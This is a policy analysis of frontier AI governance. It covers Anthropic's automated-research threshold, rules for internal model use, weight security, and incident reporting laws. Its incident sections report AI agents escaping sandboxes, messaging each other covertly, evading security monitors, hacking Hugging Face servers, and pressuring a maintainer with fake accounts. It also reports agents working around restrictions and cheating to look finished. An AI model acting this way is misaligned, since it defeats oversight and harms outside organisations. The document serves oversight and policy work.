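Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, assessed the models the company had on July 15, one week after the new wording took effect, and rated the risk from automated research as low. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was noticeably less confident this time, partly because models had reached the maximum scores on its best tests. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI had already made its research significantly faster.

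Progress was not twice as fast, according to the public report's leading indicators (early signs of where progress is heading), but Brinsa reports that this conclusion was less certain in the private version. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued.

In its November 5 review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is supposed to be reached before the danger becomes severe. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. So METR mainly disagreed with how confidently Anthropic had presented a very close judgement.

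In its May review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could automate all of it. By November this was happening. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, even though it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

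Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had to describe the same threshold to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. By then, Anthropic had also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the general pace of its progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on anything current models had shown. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

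One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Both documents can be right, since a company can expect a doubling that its latest model doesn't yet demonstrate. But someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

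The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic did not let it publish them. Outsiders could use the published part of METR's data to dispute the August verdict, but they have almost no data for checking the November one.

### What the threshold triggered

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow its research, restrict a model or postpone a release. The policy instead lists five things that the company plans to do whatever its competitors do:

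- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security, aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings and partly by having testers try to fool its methods
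- make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programmes put together
- publish the results in its risk reports, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Logging is the measure most specific to automated research. In its filing, Anthropic warns that as Claude does more of the work, some processes could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Complete records would at least let someone reconstruct what had happened, though they would be less helpful if only another copy of Claude could get through them.

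According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, when the threshold is reached, Anthropic's policy commits it to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that it updates over time. Most of these plans did not begin with the threshold. Anthropic describes them as public goals against which it will grade itself and "not hard commitments". The policy gives no deadline for completing them.

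There is some evidence of progress. Anthropic was already assessing its models' alignment before it declared the threshold met in November, and the August report relies on one such assessment. It had also announced in April that it had launched the security projects. But in a later roadmap update, after initial discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within the next one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase of that work.

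External review has also begun, but the strictest rules may not apply yet. Anthropic must arrange a full review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold. It would ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's review of the August section was part of a larger project and appeared twelve weeks after the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

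The November determination makes it less clear whether the 30-day process applies to any existing model. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it expects to build, perhaps no existing model counts as highly capable. That reading would undermine the purpose of an early warning, and the plans above include some outside review in any case. Anthropic could settle this by stating which models it considers highly capable.

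In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination and promised further reports. Its policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists the July version as current. Nothing public yet shows that the determination changed what the company does. The next risk report should provide better evidence. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, so it is due by mid-February 2027.

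### Applying the test to the published figures

Cotra applied the policy's test to METR's assessment on November 6 and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic announced the same conclusion four days later, but on different grounds. The published figures alone don't settle the matter:

| Measurement | Speed-up | Does it reach 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator in the August report, as calculated by METR | 1.97 | Almost |
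| Anthropic's models on its own index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 | Not quite, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes it |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the method |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | No |
| Anthropic's expectation for future models | Not published | Yes, according to Anthropic |

The baseline matters as much as the index. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the *fastest* extended progress made without much help from AI, which could be faster than the average over that period. If Anthropic's best run of three model generations was 15% faster than METR's baseline, for example, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.65. METR cautions that relatively slow progress before late 2025 may make the later increase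 look larger than it was.

The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. AI was already helping with some research in 2025, so METR's baseline may be faster than progress would have been without AI. If that help made the baseline 10% faster, the speed-up compared with a world without AI would be about 2.1. But Anthropic's policy requires a doubling against both rates, so the threshold is met only if the lower speed-up is at least 2.

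The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose as newer models were added, from at least 1.5 in the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and then to about 1.9 once METR included more unreleased models. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, so people with access to the company's internal information are best placed to apply the test.

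The condition on AI's role is much easier to satisfy, because the policy requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible. If METR's guess of 80% is right, AI by itself has raised the pace by 72%. That is less than a doubling, but the policy doesn't require AI to double the pace by itself. Even a much lower share than 80% might be enough.

The policy's threshold covers progress that Anthropic may "observe or expect". If it covered only observed progress, Anthropic could have pointed to the observed figure of 1.9 and waited. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a threshold based only on observation would tend to be met too late. Including expectations fixes that problem, but the policy doesn't specify how soon the doubling must arrive or how likely it must be. A company could therefore declare the threshold met at almost any time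 because it expects AI to improve itself eventually, or delay by calling its forecasts too uncertain. Adding a probability and a date, such as "more likely than not within six months", would make the threshold much easier to apply consistently. Anthropic would also have to publish enough of its forecast for others to judge it.

### Whether a company can judge its own limit

The main objection to these policies is that the company itself decides whether it has reached a limit, when reaching one would be expensive for it. This conflict of interest is especially strong for automated research. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Mowshowitz also reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit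 Trust, which limits the trust's ability to resist them.

A company can also rewrite a limit before reaching it. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company abandoned its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore weaker than many people had assumed.

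Anthropic makes a serious argument for the change, which is that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The strength of this argument depends on how much Anthropic's own progress pushes its rivals to go faster, which the policy doesn't estimate. The July revision to the threshold is harder to criticise, because Anthropic published it with a sensible reason. But Anthropic narrowed the test one week before the date on which it assessed its models, and no outside body had to approve the revision.

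The best reply to the objection is that a published threshold gives outsiders something to check. Because Anthropic had committed to a factor of two, METR could compare the August verdict with that number, and Cotra could do the same without private access. A general promise to be careful would have given them much less to check. Challenges can also have some effect. After METR's May review, Anthropic planned changes to the February report that METR expected to see in the public version.

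This reply is only partly convincing. METR's most important evidence came from access that Anthropic had chosen to give, and Anthropic decided how much of that evidence the public could see. Even if outsiders show that a company has crossed its threshold, they can't make it act differently. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and one of its founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a public post but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. When the test is this imprecise, a company can accept most of the criticism and still defend its original verdict.

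Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met, which counts against the simplest form of the objection. But the declaration is weak evidence that Anthropic, or any other company, would be as forthcoming about a threshold that required it to stop. The declaration committed the company to work that was mostly planned already, and it appeared in a document where misleading investors can bring legal liability. Some investors may even have welcomed the news that research was accelerating.

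Stronger consequences would make the threshold more useful, but they would also give the company more reason to conclude that it had not been reached. Anthropic suggests it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder safeguards, which would lower the stakes of each decision and leave less room for argument. It also thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety, and whether that case is good enough.

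## Company rules for using unreleased models in research

Thresholds matter only once a company judges that a model, or its research as a whole, has become dangerous. Well before that, the company has to decide who may use a new model, for what work and under whose supervision. These decisions are especially important before release, when the company is already using its strongest models internally and few outsiders know what they can do.

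### Why checks at release come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that before any customer uses a model, an employee could misuse it, a spy could steal it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release therefore makes less sense for AI than for cars or toys, where the main danger is to the customer. Even if a company stops using a model that misbehaves, someone can still steal the model's weights (its trained parameters) for as long as the company keeps them.

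Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them. These systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, hacking and biotechnology, so foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them.

Governments have had little view of how companies use models before releasing them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the US and UK government institutes tested models only before their public release and had no way to track models that companies used internally. California and New York now require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP notes that neither state requires disclosures specific to automated research.

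Some of the uncertainty comes from the word "deploy", which many people take to mean "release". Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts in the US and EU, and found that most could be read to cover internal use and some covered it explicitly. A company can avoid this ambiguity by stating in its policy that internal use counts as deployment.

### The three main proposals

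*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with twenty participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese as well as Western institutions. In 2024 an international group of scientists had proposed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but it was unclear what meaningful approval would involve. The paper proposes four minimum safeguards:

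- Developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even when AI does most of the work.
- They can detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power.
- They quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
- They can stop outsiders, employees and the models themselves from stealing critical AI software.

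The first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when giving up the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the researchers and software engineers.

Anthropic has probably passed this point. If Kwa is right that coding agents had made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive by the spring of 2026, losing the agents would have cut output by 60%, while losing half the staff would have cut it by roughly half, or less if the company kept its best people. Redwood's lower guess of 1.55 implies a loss of only about 35%, which makes it less clear that Anthropic had passed the point by that spring, but AI's contribution has probably grown since then. The authors warned in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so Anthropic may well have reached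 this point before the safeguards could be ready.

The other two safeguards have a separate deadline, the point at which AI agents could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to be able to do this with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. The paper doesn't give a way to measure when agents reach this point, because such rapid improvement would be hard to forecast.

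Stix and colleagues are more concerned with who makes the decisions. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. They want companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal use, set up two bodies to supervise it, limit who can use which systems, share key information with selected staff and government agencies, and plan for emergencies with governments. They expect each measure to fail sometimes, so each is meant to catch some of the problems the others miss.

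Acharya and Delaney give the government a larger role. They recommend that the US expand its evaluations of internal systems and provide companies with intelligence about threats. They also recommend that the industry learn from security practices in nuclear and biological research.

The proposals are mostly compatible. The four minimum safeguards describe results and let each company decide how to organise itself, which makes them useful for checking whether a policy works. But a company that adopted only those safeguards could easily end up with nobody responsible for achieving those results. The Apollo proposal would assign that responsibility, though it would add bureaucracy.

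### Approving a model for internal use

The Apollo proposal calls for testing a highly advanced system for scheming, and writing a system card for it, before its first internal use. Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. The internal card would go to cleared staff and relevant government agencies, so competitors needn't see it.

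METR sets a slightly lower minimum, testing for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use. This is more practical because someone has to use a model to test it. A small group with restricted access could run the tests before the company's other researchers, or their agents, get the model.

One approval isn't enough, however, because developers keep training a model and connecting it to new tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that periodically assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to evaluate misalignment risks than assessing single models at release. METR reached this conclusion after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. A company could use both approaches by reviewing each model before wide use and repeating the review whenever the model gains substantially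 more capability or access.

Google DeepMind's framework already requires a review before some large internal deployments. IFP reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would make companies explain publicly how they review risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. A company could still approve a dangerous model under the bill, but it would be harder to operate without an approval process.

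### Which tasks a model may do and which need a person

The Apollo proposal would set tiers of access based on what each person needs for their work and possibly on security clearance. AI systems can have access to other AI systems, so the tiers have to cover agents as well as staff. Otherwise, a researcher without permission to use the newest model could ask an agent with access to use it for them.

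Besides access rules, companies need rules on what an unreleased model may work on. Clymer and colleagues identify several jobs in which a model with hidden goals could do lasting damage. If it generates training data, it could pass dangerous knowledge or goals on to later models. If it runs safety experiments, it could falsify the results. If it evaluates other models, as AI systems do in some training methods, it could fail to report harmful behaviour. Clymer and colleagues therefore call for oversight of training data and experimental code, and say developers should rely on AI to assess safety evidence only if they have a compelling reason to trust that AI.

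That last condition slows research. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the obvious solution is to have another model do the reviewing. If people had to understand every change, research would move only as fast as they could read. The paper requires this only for "safety-critical details", which helps, but someone still has to decide which details those are.

A workable policy would probably sort decisions by how much damage a wrong one could do and how hard it would be to reverse. Agents could speed up training code with only automated checks, provided they can't alter the checks. A named person would have to approve a large training run, a change to a safety test, or broader permissions for the agents themselves. This approval would mean very little unless that person had enough time and knowledge to refuse.

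Each company currently decides where to draw this line. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation body, to develop guidelines on how much human oversight automated research requires and how to divide resources between improving capabilities and keeping models under control. IFP mainly wants companies and the government to have a plan ready in case capabilities start to grow extremely fast, and it isn't asking companies to commit to such guidelines yet.

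### Microsoft's rules for its models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for the company's own models, whereas the measures above mostly set rules for staff. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

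This ranking addresses a common problem. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR collected incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. So the everyday problem is agents putting task completion ahead of the rules, and a model that reliably chose to fail rather than break a rule would do this much less often.

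Such a model would also finish fewer tasks. A research agent that gives up whenever it meets a restriction is annoying to work with, and its users will be tempted to give it wider permissions. Customers will be annoyed too, and may prefer a competitor's agent that is less careful about restrictions. Microsoft would have to accept some lost work for its ranking to have any effect.

When Microsoft published the draft code, it had not yet used it in training, so it is too early to know whether the code will change how models behave. Even a successful version couldn't replace outside controls. Clymer and colleagues argue that a company's safeguards should withstand models that deliberately try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the models are trustworthy. Training a model to follow a code might provide some of that evidence, but the company would still have to check that the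 training worked.

Microsoft could make such checks under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Among other capabilities, the framework tracks whether a model can do expert-level work autonomously, including AI research, and whether it could undermine human control so effectively that nobody could reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

### Watching for misuse and stopping the work

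Agents that do AI research need a lot of computing power, which they could also use for other purposes. An agent could start an unauthorised training run, or use chips meant for an experiment to look for ways around the company's safety measures. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends that companies be able to detect any significant misuse of this kind, and suggests limits on how much computing power an experiment may use. Such limits help even if monitoring is imperfect, because they reduce the harm an agent can do before somebody notices.

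METR's Frontier Risk Report found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors agents for severe misbehaviour, and defeated it with modest effort. But METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, which were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering. This is a reason to improve the monitoring quickly, since a safeguard that depends on a model's weaknesses can stop working when the next model arrives.

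The companies were better able to stop rogue agents than to detect them. METR concluded that agents could not have kept a rogue deployment running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. But it expected rogue deployments that are harder to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

Someone must also have the authority to act. Clymer and colleagues want a response plan that restricts agents' access when they do something suspicious and shuts them down if necessary, but don't specify who should give the order. Stix and colleagues would have an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team enforce a company's rules, using technical monitoring and human review.

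Whoever is on duty in that team should probably be able to pause agents without first persuading the head of research. A mistaken pause wastes some hours of work, while a delay could give an agent time to spread. Restarting is less urgent, so the company can leave that decision to more senior people. This works only if a pause that proves unnecessary doesn't damage the career of the person who ordered it.

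### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to build better models without hiring a talented research team. Clymer and colleagues add that a model could copy itself out of the company and continue improving elsewhere, so the same protections must also work against the model itself.

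No company can currently provide this protection against the strongest attackers. IFP writes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand such attacks, though building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Companies are likely to spend too little on security because part of the harm from a theft falls on competitors and on national security.

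Governments have begun to help with standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* explains that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a reference architecture for AI data centres, with an analysis of threats and security gaps. A standard would give companies a common target, but they would still need money for the equipment.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility that would meet the highest of RAND's five security levels, protecting trained models from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses one-way data connections, and relies on mathematical verification for the most important components. According to IFP, RAND estimates that a proof-of-concept facility would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million. The larger sum is three to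 four times the annual budget that IFP wants for CAISI, but a frontier company that spends billions on data centres could afford it.

Restrictions on using the facility may be a bigger obstacle than its price. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is also designed for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Automated research needs almost the opposite, because agents constantly change software, start experiments and train new models.

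RAND believes that companies could build such facilities today with proven technology, while Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. They may differ because RAND has a narrow purpose in mind, whereas Anthropic has to keep its research and business running. A company could still use a small secure facility to test a new model before deciding whether to give its researchers access. IFP also suggests this use, since a model would be less likely to escape from there during an evaluation.

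Stronger security, even when it works, makes a company's use of its best model more exclusive. This is a drawback because, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations* acknowledges, the spread of AI capabilities can strengthen defences and prevent power from concentrating. The paper still favours caution for models that could rapidly become catastrophic, until society has shown that it can withstand attacks using them. Its proposal to keep the home government informed would reduce the secrecy without giving anyone else the weights.

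### What delays cost

Reviewing a model takes time, and a company that reviews carefully may fall behind one that doesn't. How far it falls behind depends on how fast AI is improving. Chan and colleagues estimate that software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months. At that pace, a company that always starts using its new models a week late would be working with software 3% to 4% less efficient than it could have had. That is a small loss for a chance to catch a serious problem, especially as staff can keep using the previous model during the review.

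If software efficiency doubled every two weeks, as it does near the end of Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion, the same week's delay would leave the company's software nearly 30% less efficient than it would otherwise be. Review would therefore reduce efficiency most when models were changing fastest and most needed checking. Companies would find it easier to keep to a review period they had agreed on beforehand, and easier still if their competitors had to do the same.

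Restricting a single model can slow research less than expected, because researchers can switch to other models, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra. For the same reason, a rule that covers only the newest model may leave most of the research, and some of its risks, unaffected.

Governments could also make careful internal rules more attractive. Stix and colleagues suggest a partnership in which companies tell the government about their internal systems and receive access to energy and stronger security in return. A company short of electricity might consider that a good trade, and less open competitors would not get the same benefits.

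## Incidents with AI agents and what companies must report

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, agents running on those models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out autonomously.

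OpenAI announced its part in the attack two days after its own alarm went off. The law may not have required the company to tell anyone, because the reporting rules in force mostly cover serious physical harm or models already on the market.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the test, an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents had fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI sells, because the company wanted to learn what its models could do. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no permission to use the internet or to communicate with agents working on other tasks. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

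Some of the tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched outside services for answers. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they believed that OpenAI would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

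Some agents refused to join the attack, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. One had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead when another agent told it to. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, so stronger containment would have dealt with only part of the problem.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), published ten days after the first announcement, reports that the agents had reached more outside services than OpenAI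 first disclosed, including an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. OpenAI linked the two events the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

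OpenAI could have acted much earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes two missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A third chance came on July 5, when security staff investigated an outage the agents had caused and closed off one of the agents' routes. But the people in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet.

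### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also built stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet, and began training agents to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, when it uses tools in training or testing. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many training runs this way, but not the tests involved in the incident. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because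 OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is much more sceptical of such monitoring. He argues that spotting bad behaviour in one agent's record is very different from raising useful alarms across millions of records. The June alert suggests a further difficulty, since people let the test continue after it went off. OpenAI has responded with clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

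Keeping the usual safeguards on would also help. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But a company can't measure a model's full hacking ability with safeguards on, so some tests will remain dangerous and need much better containment than ordinary research.

### Other incidents in 2026

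OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble outside the company. In May, thousands of them allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The agents used the site, a dormant wiki, to send each other messages. On July 20, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where developers share code.

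Other developers soon reported incidents too. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Axios reports that Meta disclosed its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July, during a test with internet access on and safeguards against hacking turned off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. IFP describes the Anthropic and AISI incidents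 as similar to OpenAI's but less involved.

On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

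In one of those cases, an almost trivial one, Anthropic's smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". OpenAI's agents did far more damage at Hugging Face, but OpenAI detected and announced that incident within about ten days of the break-in. An incident's severity is evidently a poor guide to how well a company monitors its agents.

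These are only the incidents that companies noticed and chose to disclose. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar. These developers may have better containment, weaker models or less willingness to disclose failures, and outsiders can't tell which.

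### What a reporting system needs

A reporting law first has to define an incident. If the definition requires deaths or enormous damage, governments will mostly receive reports of things they already know about. Arnold and Llerena would base the definition on whether an event is likely to change what the government or public understands about the risks. This would include surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and security failures. A broad definition is manageable if the reports are short. An agency should also be able to revise the definition, because some events stop being informative once people understand them well.

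The deadline has to allow for how little companies know at first. OpenAI was still finding affected services ten days after its announcement. A short notice within a few days, followed by a fuller report, would avoid taking staff away from containing the problem. Arnold and Llerena think companies can take longer to submit a detailed report on many incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. Most of the two months that Anthropic had the police tip would not count against it. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring each report to give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, and by investigating companies where the gap is often long.

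Whoever receives the reports needs the expertise to assess them and the power to ask for more information. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face attack that a brief summary would not answer, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI answered many of these in its August account, but it did so voluntarily.

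Companies also need assurance that their secrets will stay secret. Without it, they will report as little as possible and may even look less hard for problems. If a law requires companies to report whatever a risk assessment finds but sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can report less by doing a worse assessment.

Finally, someone has to share the lessons from incidents with other companies. A flaw in widely used software can affect many companies, and other developers could have checked their own tests for the behaviour that OpenAI's team saw in May. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal hub to collect and analyse AI incidents. Existing public incident databases depend on continued support from the organisations that run them, whereas a law could guarantee the hub's future.

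### How the rules compare

The table compares three laws with two bills before the US Congress. The last column applies each rule to the Hugging Face attack.

| Rule | Status | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Would it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
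| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No, because it was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Disputed |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in House committee in September | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control without any harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Department of Commerce | Probably |
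| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, sent to House committee in June | Attempts to evade control, dangerous capabilities and near misses | 7 days, or sooner for imminent risks | Department of Commerce | Yes, if the department had designated the model |

### Whether state law required a report

IFP claims that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. This is certainly true for New York, whose law had not taken effect in July 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March. But New York defines an incident the same way California does, as does Illinois's SB 315, so a similar attack in 2027 would raise the same questions there as in California.

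It is less clear whether California's law requires companies to report the attack. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers require harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and the attack injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

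When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish the task. The evidence for deception is now stronger. In August, The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding people.

The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was supposed to elicit hacking of an assigned target, so Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED, however, states without qualification that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Agents had also reached the internet without permission in May, during ordinary training rather than an evaluation.

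Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that current models could cause a loss of control, which a regulator could cite as evidence of increased risk. But stealing test answers is far less serious than killing more than 50 people, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that the attack revealed a security failure without making a catastrophe materially more likely.

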